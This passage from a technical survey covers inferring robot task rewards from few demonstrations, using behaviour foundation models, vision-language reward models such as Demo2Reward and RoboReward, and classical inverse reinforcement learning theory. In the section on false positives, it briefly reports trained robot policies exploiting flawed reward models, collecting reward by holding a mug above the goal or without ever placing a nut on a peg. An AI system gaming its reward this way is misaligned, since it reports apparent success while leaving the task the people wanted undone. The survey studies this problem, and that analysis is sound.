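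I-BFM completed the carrying task in 94.3% of trials under normal conditions and in 89.3% after the robot had fallen, compared with 1.3% for a baseline that relied on a planner. This supports the step from reward to policy in a task with physical contact, but it is little evidence about inferring rewards, because people wrote the rewards.

One design choice in pretraining is relevant to demonstrations. An earlier version of I-BFM formed some of its training vectors by averaging B over the next eight steps of recorded motion. Han and colleagues note that this average can blur the distinction between states that require different first actions, so they also train the policy with separate targets one step and eight steps ahead.

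### Blurred rewards

The least-squares fit loses any detail that the features do not distinguish. Suppose B again separates only the left and right halves of the table, each half accounts for 50% of the pretraining data, and the true reward is 1 only in a corner of the left half that accounts for 5%. Then z = (0.05, 0), and the implied reward is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 across the whole left half. The policy therefore gets no more implied reward for moving the mug from the middle of that half into the corner.

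Cetin, Touati and Ollivier call this reward blurring in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024). They address it by making the finer features depend on coarser information about the task. In the example, the first entries of z could identify the left half, and the remaining entries could then describe positions within it. The encoding would no longer be linear in the reward. The gain was moderate and came mainly in tasks that needed spatial precision or behaviour beyond the training data.

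Cetin and colleagues conclude that a lack of expressive power was not the main limitation in the environments they tested. They attribute some very poor earlier results to the omission of standard techniques for learning from recorded data. With these techniques, general FB agents performed nearly as well as recent single-task agents on D4RL, a common benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. Blurring is a real drawback of a fixed linear encoding, but the quality of the pretraining may matter more on ordinary walking and running tasks.

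### Can one representation cover every reward?

The guarantee that π_z is optimal for every reward assumes an exact factorisation. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that, with finitely many states and actions, F and B need at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, because the successor measure is a matrix of full rank. The corridor with three cells and two actions needs six dimensions. With continuous states, no finite number is enough.

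Zheng and colleagues prove that, for any smaller d, the error in the predicted optimal return is arbitrarily large for some rewards. The two-sided table shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is +1 in one part of the left half and −1 in an equally common part of the same half. These rewards cancel in E_ρ[B(s)r(s)], so z is zero and the implied reward is zero everywhere. Multiplying the reward by a thousand makes the true returns a thousand times larger but leaves z at zero.

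The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show how often such rewards occur. Pirotta and colleagues used only 50 to 100 dimensions for robots with continuous states, and their policies still matched the expert on some tasks. For few-shot inference, the practical risk is that the features don't capture a distinction the task depends on. More demonstrations would then produce the same uninformative average.

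FB is also difficult to train. F predicts the visits of π_z, but π_z chooses its actions using F, so each changes the target for the other. Zheng and colleagues find that the standard convergence argument does not apply to this loop, and FB had trouble converging in small test problems. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. For a new reward, it picks the action with the highest predicted return.

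In the small problems, one-step FB's errors were 100,000 times smaller than FB's. Across ten control domains, it performed 24% better on average on new rewards without further training. However, its policies are only one improvement step from the policy that collected the data, so they may not be optimal. Zheng and colleagues suggest using them as a starting point for fine-tuning.

### When the dynamics change

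F counts visits under the dynamics of the pretraining environment. If someone moved the barrier in Yu and colleagues' maze, π_z would still act as if the old gap were open. The implied reward r_z might still mark the goal, so a designer could train a new policy on it, as with PEMIRL. But B also comes from the old dynamics, so it might represent two places as similar because a short route used to connect them.

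Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, keep the pretrained networks and change only how they choose z. They start from the cloning rule, which minimises the average difference between the actions of π_z and the expert's over the demonstrated states. Because the expert would visit those states in different proportions under new dynamics, they instead choose the z with the lowest error under the worst proportions within a set limit.

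Suppose 90% of the demonstrated steps are easy and 10% are hard, and an adversary may shift 20% of the weight from easy steps to hard ones.

| Candidate | Error on easy steps | Error on hard steps | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| z₂ | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.255 | 0.265 |

The ordinary rule picks z₁ and the robust rule picks z₂. The robust choice is slightly less accurate if the proportion of hard steps stays the same, but its accuracy falls much less if hard steps become more common.

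If the next-state probabilities change by at most ε′ for every action, the distribution of visited states changes by at most γε′/(1 − γ), with both changes measured in total variation. This bound sets the limit on the adversary. With γ = 0.98, a 1% change in the dynamics could shift up to 49% of the visits. RBFM-Light, the simpler version of the method, allows any shift within its limit, including some that no physical change could cause. RBFM-Heavy allows only distributions that the expert could produce under some dynamics, so it is less conservative but slower.

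Agrawal and colleagues tested RBFM-Light and RBFM-Heavy on twelve tasks with the walker, the four-legged robot and the half-cheetah. They changed properties such as body mass, joint friction and motor strength, and used four demonstrations per task from the original environment. In most settings, RBFM-Heavy did best, followed by RBFM-Light, and the cloning rule lost performance fastest as the changes grew. Inference took 1 minute for the cloning rule, 5 for RBFM-Light and 10 for RBFM-Heavy, compared with more than five hours for robust methods that train on one task at a time.

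The advantage depended on good pretraining. On one walker task, the methods did not clearly differ with 100,000 recorded transitions, but they differed consistently with a million. A larger limit on the adversary made performance decline more gradually but modestly reduced it in the original environment. The expert demonstrations also came from a pretrained behaviour foundation model, so some π_z could probably reproduce them closely. This favours all three FB methods over the single-task baselines.

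Other remedies try to identify the new dynamics rather than prepare for the worst case. According to Agrawal and colleagues, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* infers the dynamics with an additional encoder, which requires pretraining data from many versions of the environment. The robust rule needs data from only one version, but it fixes z before the dynamics change and does not identify what changed. Its z is also a compromise between matching the expert and guarding against unfamiliar conditions, so the reward it implies is not necessarily a better estimate of what the demonstrator wanted.

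## Adapting vision-language reward models with a few demonstrations

A vision-language model takes text and images as input and outputs text. It converts both inputs into tokens, which are small pieces represented as vectors, and learns how they relate from internet-scale data. To use such a model for rewards, a person writes an instruction such as "push the mug to the left corner", and a program passes it to the model with frames from the robot's attempt. The instruction's tokens replace the task embedding z. PEMIRL's z had three numbers that had meaning only within one family of tasks. Instructions can describe both pushing a mug and opening a drawer, and the same model can score both tasks.

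This also changes the purpose of a demonstration. The words "left corner" rule out the left edge and the laptop before anyone has pushed the mug. But it is still unclear how the model will apply those words to the images. For instance, it may or may not count a mug as being in the corner while the gripper is still holding it above the table. The methods below use demonstrations mainly to correct such judgements.

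### Progress, success and comparison

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to produce the three usual kinds of output.

| Output | Values | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0, 0.1, …, 1 | The score of the current frame |
| Success | 0 or 1 | 1 if the task is complete |
| Comparison | −1 or +1 | +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal than an earlier one |

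A program reads the number from the model's text and uses it as the reward. A progress or success score takes about a third of a second. This is slow for a control loop, so the program requests a new score every ten steps and repeats the last one in between. A comparison takes about seven seconds because the model writes a short explanation first.

Wu and colleagues need no manual labels for training, because they assume that later frames of a recorded demonstration show more progress. A frame 60% of the way through gets the label 0.6. If the arm spends the first 30 of 50 steps reaching for the mug, the label reaches 0.6 before the mug has moved.

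*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats progress as a value function, which estimates how promising a state is, rather than as a reward for being in that state. When training a policy, rewarding the change in progress gives a total of 1 on any route from start to finish, as with reward shaping. Wu and colleagues' method uses the progress score itself as the reward, so a robot that holds the mug at a score of 0.9 for twenty steps collects 18. Finishing the task gives a higher total only if the episode continues afterwards and the robot keeps receiving 1 per step.

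### General reward models without demonstrations of the task

A general reward model needs examples of failure, but large robot datasets contain mostly successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns successes into failures by changing the instructions. For example, it pairs a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. This is hindsight relabelling in reverse and serves the same purpose as MPG's mismatched pairs. *RoboReward* also cuts videos short to show partly completed tasks, and adds real failures that people scored.

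They then trained Qwen3-VL to score whole episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). On test episodes with new task descriptions, the version with 8 billion parameters was off by 0.665 points on average. This was the lowest error of the 22 models they tested, though GPT-5 mini was close at 0.691. The general models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Without the artificial failures, the error of a version with 4 billion parameters rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

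Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the training data. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward achieved most of the improvement that human judgement did, without a demonstration of either task. Training took only 6,000 steps per task, while PEMIRL needed millions to train a new policy. However, the training with RoboReward started from a policy pretrained on many robot demonstrations.

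Wu and colleagues' results in simulation are less clear. They started with an imitation policy that succeeded in 55.6% of episodes on held-out tasks. Training on their progress reward raised this to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for the true reward. Training on the sum of the progress, success and comparison rewards gave 55.3%. With Robometer, another general reward model from 2026, the policy reached 57.4%, and with RoboReward it fell to 53.4%, though RoboReward was built to score whole episodes and was used here to give a reward every ten steps. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the scores varied by one to three points between evaluations, so the ranking is uncertain.

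The differences were larger in their experiments on real robots. They used the progress scores to select the robot's better attempts and trained the policy to imitate those. Success rose on all four tasks, from 8.3% to 88.3% for pulling a tissue out of a box and by 12 to 18 percentage points on the others. When they scored the attempts with the original Qwen3-VL instead, success on the tissue task reached 95.0%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 46.7% to 18.3%. A general model can thus work very well on one task and do harm on another, and a designer without demonstrations or test episodes cannot easily predict which will happen.

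### Putting a demonstration in the model's input

Ma and colleagues' method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), gives the model a demonstration as part of its input and leaves its weights unchanged. Like the transformer encoders described earlier, the model processes the demonstration in a single pass, but unlike them, it was not trained on a family of related tasks.

GVL prompts a vision-language model to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each frame of a video. When Ma and colleagues supplied the frames in order, the estimates rose steadily even if the robot failed, apparently because the model relied on the order of the frames instead of their content. GVL therefore shuffles the frames and indicates only which one came first. The demonstration's frames appear earlier in the prompt, also shuffled, each labeled with the correct percentage.

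GVL was tested with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, on 250 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress. Performance was measured by the rank correlation between the predicted completion percentages and the true order of the frames in expert videos, where 1 is a perfect match. One demonstration raised the median correlation from 0.12 to 0.37. On 13 of the tasks, the average kept improving with up to five demonstrations. Videos of people doing the same tasks also helped.

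A correlation of 0.37 is still weak, and a model that orders an expert's frames correctly may still give failures high scores. Ma and colleagues tested how well the model separates successes from failures on six simulated tasks. They classified an attempt as successful if its correlation was above 0.5, since the frames of a failed attempt are harder to put in order. Adding one demonstration raised precision from 71% to 85%, while recall stayed at about 70%.

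Ma and colleagues also used GVL with one demonstration to train policies for a real robot, giving more weight to recorded actions that increased the predicted percentage. These policies did better than ordinary imitation on four of seven tasks, the same on one and worse on two. The correlation was below 0.2 on the last two, which they attribute to the overhead camera not showing progress clearly enough. With only ten trials per task, most of the differences are small.

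Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, had less success with this approach. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a demonstration and asked it whether a second video showed success. On both tasks they tried, policies trained on its answers did worse than policies trained on answers it gave without the demonstration. They suspect that the longer input made the question harder. Qwen3-VL-8B is much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the result may not apply to them.

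### Demo2Reward: using demonstrations to rewrite the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues' own method, Demo2Reward, uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to find a better instruction for the reward model before policy training begins. The reward model is again Qwen3-VL-8B with fixed weights. It takes five frames and an instruction, and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. Demo2Reward resembles the rules that search for the best z while keeping the forward-backward networks fixed, but it searches over sentences instead.

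A person first labels the steps of each demonstration at which the task is complete. The algorithm then makes a clip ending at every step, so three demonstrations of 100 steps give 300 clips, some finished and some unfinished. The search works as follows:

1. Score every clip using the current instruction, and compare the scores with the labels.
2. Give a second vision-language model the instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the reward model misjudged.
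3. Have the second model write a new instruction.
4. Score every clip again, and keep the new instruction if it improves the objective.
5. Repeat for 100 rounds.

The objective is

TNR + 0.01 · TPR

The true negative rate (TNR) is the fraction of unfinished clips that get a 0, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of finished clips that get a 1. Suppose that with one instruction, every finished clip gets a 1, but so do 2% of the unfinished clips. That instruction scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. With another instruction, no unfinished clip gets a 1, but only 10% of the finished clips do. It scores 1 + 0.001 = 1.001, so the search ranks it higher.

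An instruction that always leads to a 0 scores exactly 1, and the search rarely recovers once it finds such an instruction. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times, using two sizes of the second model, and keep the best instruction. Each run takes 1.5 to 4 hours, but they can run in parallel. The new instruction adds no overhead to policy training compared with the original.

### Why a false positive does more harm than a missed success

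Suppose the robot gets its reward at the end of the episode, and the reward model rewards a random half of successes and no failures. The average reward is then 0.5 for a success and 0 for a failure. The best policy is the same as it would be with an error-free reward model, but learning takes longer.

Now suppose the model recognises every success but also rewards holding the mug above the corner. Holding the mug there earns a reward of 1, the same as finishing the task, and the robot is likely to discover it first. Putting the mug down then earns nothing extra. Such states might make up only 1% of the demonstration clips, but a trained policy could end every episode in one. The false-positive rate on demonstrations can therefore greatly understate the effect of these errors on the trained policy.

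Missing some successes is harmless, but if the model never detects any, the policy has nothing to learn from. The objective therefore still includes a small term for true positives.

Gumbsch and colleagues saw this exploitation on a simulated task in which a robot must place a nut on a peg. When they used the original instruction to reward the robot at every step, the policy collected more and more reward but never completed the task. Policies exploited the frozen version of DVD in much the same way.

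The table shows the percentage of unfinished and finished clips that received a 1 before and after the search.

| Task | Unfinished, before | Unfinished, after | Finished, before | Finished, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in a container | 26.1 | 0 | 100 | 68.8 |
| Placing a nut on a peg | 5.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3 |
| Fitting a square nut on a square peg | 1.4 | 0 | 33.3 | 6.7 |

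Demo2Reward removed every false positive, but only on the clips it used for the search. The unfinished clips all come from demonstrations that later succeeded, so they show the can on its way to the container but not on the floor or stuck against the rim. Unlike MPG's discriminator, Demo2Reward's instruction stays fixed once policy training starts, so the method cannot use such failures to correct it.

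### What the new instructions contain

Some of the changes are sensible, such as the new requirement that the can be stable inside a compartment, with the gripper no longer touching it. Others are strange. The new instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout. In a repeat search for the box-closing task, the new instruction required the robot to lift the box off the table, which the original task description did not mention.

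Policies trained with three different instructions for the same task reached similar success rates. Several instructions can thus fit the same few demonstrations, just as several reward functions can. These instructions may produce different rewards when the scene changes, for example if there is no green dot. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that Demo2Reward could overfit if the visual conditions change after the demonstrations, and suggest using several camera angles or keeping the new instruction close to the original.

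Demo2Reward also needs an initial instruction. Inferring the task description from the demonstrations alone would be closer to what PEMIRL's encoder does, but Gumbsch and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Results with Demo2Reward

The main comparison used four simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, with three demonstrations each and ten training runs. Even with the true reward, success peaked at about 60% to 80%. Demo2Reward did better than every other vision-language reward and increased success rates by up to 40%. On the coffee machine task, it came close to the true reward. Training with GVL or the original instruction sometimes succeeded on some tasks, but training with RoboReward almost never did.

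This result is surprising because RoboReward reached 50% and 80% on a real robot. Gumbsch and colleagues tried several ways of scaling its scores, but none produced consistent success. They suggest that a model trained on real videos may transfer poorly to simulated ones. If so, RoboReward's low error on its own benchmark is weak evidence of how it will perform in a very different setting.

Demo2Reward also beat the original instruction on the can and square-peg tasks. On the square peg, it did so even though the new instruction recognised only 6.7% of finished clips, compared with 33.3% for the original, which supports prioritising fewer false positives. However, the 6.7% includes clips from just after the task was completed, while the robot got its reward only at the end of each episode, when the model may have recognised success more often.

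Gumbsch and colleagues tested Demo2Reward on a real robot arm with one task, covering a pot with a lid. They used ten demonstrations to search for a new instruction and did three training runs. After about 100 episodes, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success check. That check tested only whether the gripper was in the right position, while the new instruction also required it to let go of the lid. The result therefore doesn't show that the model followed every part of the instruction.

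The policies in these experiments learned directly from the demonstrations as well as from the reward. This was true for every reward compared, so it doesn't explain Demo2Reward's advantage, but it means the success rates don't measure what a policy could learn from the reward alone.

### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

People can also show what they want by choosing between two outcomes. The usual model gives the probability that someone prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 as

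exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are their total rewards. This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two options, so the partition function is easy to compute. If someone prefers a push to the left corner over one that ends halfway along the left edge, that is evidence for the corner as the goal, which a single push to the corner could not provide. A comparison can also rank two failures, while demonstrations rarely include any. On the other hand, each comparison gives only one of two answers, whereas a demonstration picks out one trajectory from a huge number and shows how to do the task.

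Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained transformers to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without updating the weights for each new person. They were motivated by people's disagreements over which language model answers are better, but tested the method on synthetic data and food choices. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited comparisons. Adding response times helps because a slow choice suggests a weak preference. With 16 food choices from people unlike those in training, this raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons alone are fundamentally insufficient, but their proof covers only the simplified transformer. Under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover a person's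 reward from enough varied comparisons, so the limitation comes from the network, not the data.

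## Comparison with classical inverse reinforcement learning

The methods described so far all use information from earlier tasks, exploration data or a pretrained vision-language model. Classical IRL learns each task's reward from that task's demonstrations alone. It needs more demonstrations of each new task but no earlier data, and it makes no assumption about how the new task resembles others.

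### The cost in demonstrations

Suppose, for illustration, that meta-training uses 100 tasks with 20 demonstrations each, or 2,000 in total. Each new task then needs 5 demonstrations, while classical IRL needs 20 to learn an equally good reward, which is roughly where learning from scratch caught up with MandRIL in SpriteWorld. The few-shot method saves 15 demonstrations per new task, so it uses fewer in total from the 134th new task onward (2,000/15 ≈ 133.3). If the meta-training demonstrations already exist, it saves demonstrations from the first new task.

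The break-even point depends heavily on the saving per task and the number of meta-training tasks. If classical IRL needed only 10 demonstrations per task, breaking even would take 400 new tasks. With the original saving but 1,000 meta-training tasks, it would take 1,334. But the designer may need rewards for the meta-training tasks anyway. Classical IRL would then need the same 2,000 demonstrations, so meta-training would require no extra ones.

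The calculation also assumes that demonstrations of new tasks are expensive. MPG had no clear advantage with 200 demonstrations of the new task, so it may offer little benefit where people can record demonstrations cheaply.

### Environments and computation

The methods also differ in what they need before and after the new demonstration arrives.

| Method | Before the new task | To infer the new reward |
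|---|---|---|
| Classical IRL | Nothing | Repeated policy training in the new task |
| PEMIRL | Unlabelled demonstrations and an environment to practise in | One pass through the encoder |
| MandRIL | Grouped demonstrations and a full model of the dynamics | A few gradient steps, each with a new policy calculation |
| MPG | Grouped demonstrations | Training two reward networks and a policy in the new task |
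| Forward-backward features | Exploration data | An average of features |

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that reinforcement learning accounts for most of the computation in any IRL method. Even the adversarial version of classical IRL must rerun its whole loop for every task.

PEMIRL moves most of this work to meta-training, which took about 32 million simulation steps in the maze. Suppose classical IRL needed 5.4 million steps per task, as many as PEMIRL took to train a new policy after the maze's barrier was moved. PEMIRL's existing policy needs no further training in the original maze, so the two methods would have used about the same number of steps after six tasks there. With the barrier moved, PEMIRL also needs about 5.4 million steps per task, so it loses most of its advantage in the setting where an inferred reward is most useful.

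### What one expert can reveal

The theory of classical IRL is much more developed, but its first result is negative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness with weight λ. They prove that every reward consistent with the expert's policy π has the form

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ ∑ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

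where the sum is over next states s′. We can choose any function v of the state, and the resulting reward makes π optimal, with v as its value function. Unlimited demonstrations would reveal π exactly but nothing about v.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. In the corridor with three cells and two actions, the reward has six values. The two action probabilities in each cell add up to one, so the policy has only three independent numbers. This leaves three degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each cell. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state can remove this freedom, as in the result by Fu and colleagues, but only if the true reward has that form.

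### Experts in different environments

Another way to remove the freedom is to observe the same preferences under different conditions. Suppose someone pushes a mug to the same goal on a dry table and on a slippery one. The formula applies to both tables, with a separate unknown function v for each. Both versions must give the same reward, so setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for every state and action. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

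Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can easily check. With |S| states, the two functions have 2|S| unknown values. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank 2|S| − 1. The corridor has six equations with six unknowns, so the rank must be five. One degree of freedom remains because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

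The two experts can even share an environment if they have different discount factors. This works only if the available actions have sufficiently different effects.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Adding a reward for sunshine raises every policy's return by the same amount, so no behaviour can reveal it. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot affect the weather.

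### From exact policies to real demonstrations

These theorems assume that we know the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, shows why this matters with a two-state example, where the true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so both experts act nearly at random. The rank condition holds, but the negative of the true reward also explains the behaviour almost perfectly. In a new environment where the actions matter, this negated reward encourages the agent to leave the state that the experts valued.

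Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle θ, which measures how differently the two environments constrain the reward. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, a policy trained on that reward in any new environment loses at most

ε̂ / (c · sin²(θ/2))

where c depends on the problem. At 90 degrees, sin²(θ/2) is 0.5. At 10 degrees it is about 0.0076, which makes the bound 66 times larger. With a single expert, they can guarantee transfer only to environments similar to the original.

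The bound is more useful for comparing environments than for predicting the actual loss. For the usual entropy bonus, it contains the factor |A|^(2 + 1/(1 − γ)), where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 17 million. Their grid-world experiments confirmed that larger angles lead to better transfer, but used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert, far more than in a few-shot setting.

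*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduces the number of demonstrations by having the expert act next in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In one experiment, the algorithm could choose among ten random environments with 20 states each. After 100 trajectories, the researchers tested the results in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, for training sets in which all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree and for sets in which some were much more alike than others.

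| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen actively | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, environments taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from demonstrations in one environment transferred worse than behavioral cloning. The inferred reward had a separate value for every state and action, so demonstrations from one environment left many of those values undetermined. Inferring a reward therefore does not guarantee better transfer than copying actions.

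The researchers prove that more demonstrations in the available environments reduce only part of the error, because a new environment can depend on aspects of the reward that none of those environments reveal. Their guarantees also require finitely many states and a reward that is linear in known features.

### Averaging all compatible rewards

Often there is only one environment and no way to collect more data. For this case, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, by Lazzati and Metelli, proposes using the average, or centroid, of all rewards compatible with the demonstrations. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the average reward also has the lowest average loss over the compatible rewards.

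The set of compatible rewards is infinitely large, so Lazzati and Metelli have to average over a bounded part of it. Limiting every reward value to between −1 and 1 would make some expert policies more likely than others before anyone had seen a demonstration. They limit the value function and the advantages instead, which removes this bias in the original environment.

For a deterministic, optimal expert, the centroid is then 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For a maximum-entropy expert who can reach every state, it is log π(a|s). The basic adversarial discriminator learned the same reward in the earlier example.

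The centroid therefore encourages the policy to copy the expert. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the movement commands in a simulated grid world, the new policy still mostly repeated the expert's commands. If a robot's left and right commands were swapped, a centroid reward could similarly lead it to push the mug the wrong way. Without knowledge of which rewards are plausible, the method has no basis for favoring rewards that depend on the mug's position over rewards that depend on the commands. A prior learned from other pushing tasks could supply that knowledge.

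The amount of data needed depends strongly on the expert. Suppose there are 20 states and four actions, and the expert reaches even the rarest state in half of its trajectories. If the expert is deterministic, about 12 demonstrations are enough to compute the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. If the expert is stochastic and gives every action a probability of at least 0.1, the bound for an error of 0.1 is about 2.5 million demonstrations. This bound is probably pessimistic. Even a perfect estimate of the centroid may not be close to the expert's true reward.

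### Which guarantees cover a learned embedding

Some of these results still apply when an encoder chooses the reward, but none shows that it will choose the right one.

| Result | Application to a learned embedding |
|---|---|
| One expert leaves a free value for each state | Still limits what demonstrations from one environment can prove |
| Two experts identify the reward | Does not apply to ordinary meta-training, where the tasks have different rewards |
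| Two experts identify a linear reward | Could apply to fixed features φ(s) if they can express the true reward |
| Two nearly optimal experts guarantee transfer | Applies to any reward that passes the test in a finite environment, however a method found it |
| A state-only reward is recoverable | Covers PEMIRL's reward network under ideal training, but not its encoder |
| The centroid minimises average loss | Does not cover a prior learned from other tasks |

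Rolland and colleagues adapt their rank condition to rewards that are linear in fixed features. Their theorem requires the exact policies of two experts with the same reward. The forward-backward method instead averages features from demonstrations in one environment, so the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting z is correct.

Context-based methods instead assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, as *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* states explicitly. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same assumption, but adapts rewards by changing the weights. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives bounds for tasks from a different distribution, but they concern agents that learn by collecting reward, not encoders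 that infer a reward from demonstrations.

### Demonstrations of unfamiliar tasks

If a new task comes from outside the training distribution, a learned prior can lead to high probability being assigned to the wrong reward. Suppose the goal position for the mug in every meta-training task was either the left corner, at −1, or the right corner, at +1, with equal probability. The mug's final position varies around the goal with a standard deviation of 0.3. A new demonstrator wants the mug at −0.3, slightly left of the middle, and puts it there.

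Bayes' rule compares only the two familiar goals. The final position is 0.7 from the left corner and 1.3 from the right, so the odds in favour of the left are

exp((1.3² − 0.7²) / (2 × 0.3²)) ≈ 786

This gives the left corner a probability of 99.9%, though the demonstrator wanted neither corner. A second identical demonstration raises the odds to more than 600,000 to one, so here more data increases the probability the method assigns to the wrong reward.

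The posterior does not show how badly the left corner explains the demonstration, because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the familiar tasks. If the left corner were the goal, the mug would end up at least this far from it only about 2% of the time. One such push could be an accident, but five in a row would be strong evidence of an unfamiliar task.

A wider range of training goals would prevent this mistake, but the method could still infer the wrong reward from a demonstrator who had no goal position in mind.

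A trained encoder may not even output the correct posterior for its own model. In amortised inference, a network is trained to infer parameters from any later dataset. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for this purpose, warns that on unfamiliar data the output can deviate from the Bayesian posterior and reflect the training distribution and the network's own tendencies. In a simple experiment on estimating averages, *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) found that the error generally grew as the data departed further from the assumed model. The review *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) calls the effect of such mismatches an open question and cites experiments with conflicting results. None of this work tests reward inference, but PEMIRL's encoder performs the same kind of inference.

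*BayesFlow 2* can check how typical a dataset's learned summary is of the training data. A designer could apply the same check to an encoder's hidden features. Checking z might be less reliable, because a three-number z may have lost the information that made the demonstration unusual.

Neighbouring fields offer limited direct evidence. *Meta-DT* (2024) notes that most meta-reinforcement-learning studies test new goals within the range of the training goals. In one exception, it reports training an ant on directions from 0 to 270 degrees and testing it on the remaining quarter of the circle, where its method beat the baselines. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that CORRO, an existing method, did adequately on familiar tasks but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Both papers evaluate policies,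 not inferred rewards.

After one push to −0.3, classical IRL leaves the goal ambiguous or overfits to the exact path. If its reward can represent the true goal, demonstrations from different starting positions will gradually rule out the other explanations, but these demonstrations cannot help a fixed reward network that represents only corner goals.

Adapting the weights gives a compromise between the demonstrations and the prior. In the earlier example with one weight, the demonstration favoured θ = 4 and the prior favoured θ = 0, so the result was 2. If n demonstrations each contribute the same loss, the result is 4n/(n + 1), which is 3.33 for five demonstrations and 3.81 for twenty. More demonstrations bring the result closer to the value they favour, which is a good reason to fine-tune the reward network when a demonstration looks unfamiliar and more are available.

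### Imperfect demonstrators

Both approaches need a model of how people's preferences lead to their actions. The usual models assume that the demonstrator either acts optimally or makes random mistakes, with worse mistakes being less likely. Skalse and Abate (2022) say in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such models are known to be wrong in most applications.

Some errors are harmless. Suppose the true reward is 2 for pushing the mug to the left corner and 0 for the two other outcomes. The maximum-entropy model predicts a left push 79% of the time, but a less consistent demonstrator might push left only 58% of the time. Fitting the model to this behaviour gives the left push a reward of about 1 instead of 2, but it is still the best push.

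A systematic mistake is worse than a random one. If a demonstrator always stops five centimetres short because the camera angle is misleading, the inferred goal will be five centimetres short too, and more demonstrations will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, derive exact conditions that determine which errors a wide class of behavioural models can tolerate. They argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate.

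Data from other tasks do not automatically solve this problem. If every demonstrator stops short, the shared reward network will learn that this is what people want. If only the new demonstrator does so, the prior might correct the mistake, but it might equally override an unusual preference. Skalse and Abate suggest reducing such errors by adding detail to the behavioural model by hand or by learning the model from data. Learning it would need some independent information about people's goals, because behaviour alone does not distinguish a strange goal from a consistent mistake.

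Yu and colleagues' simulated experts hardly test this, and human demonstrators could be much harder for both PEMIRL and classical IRL.

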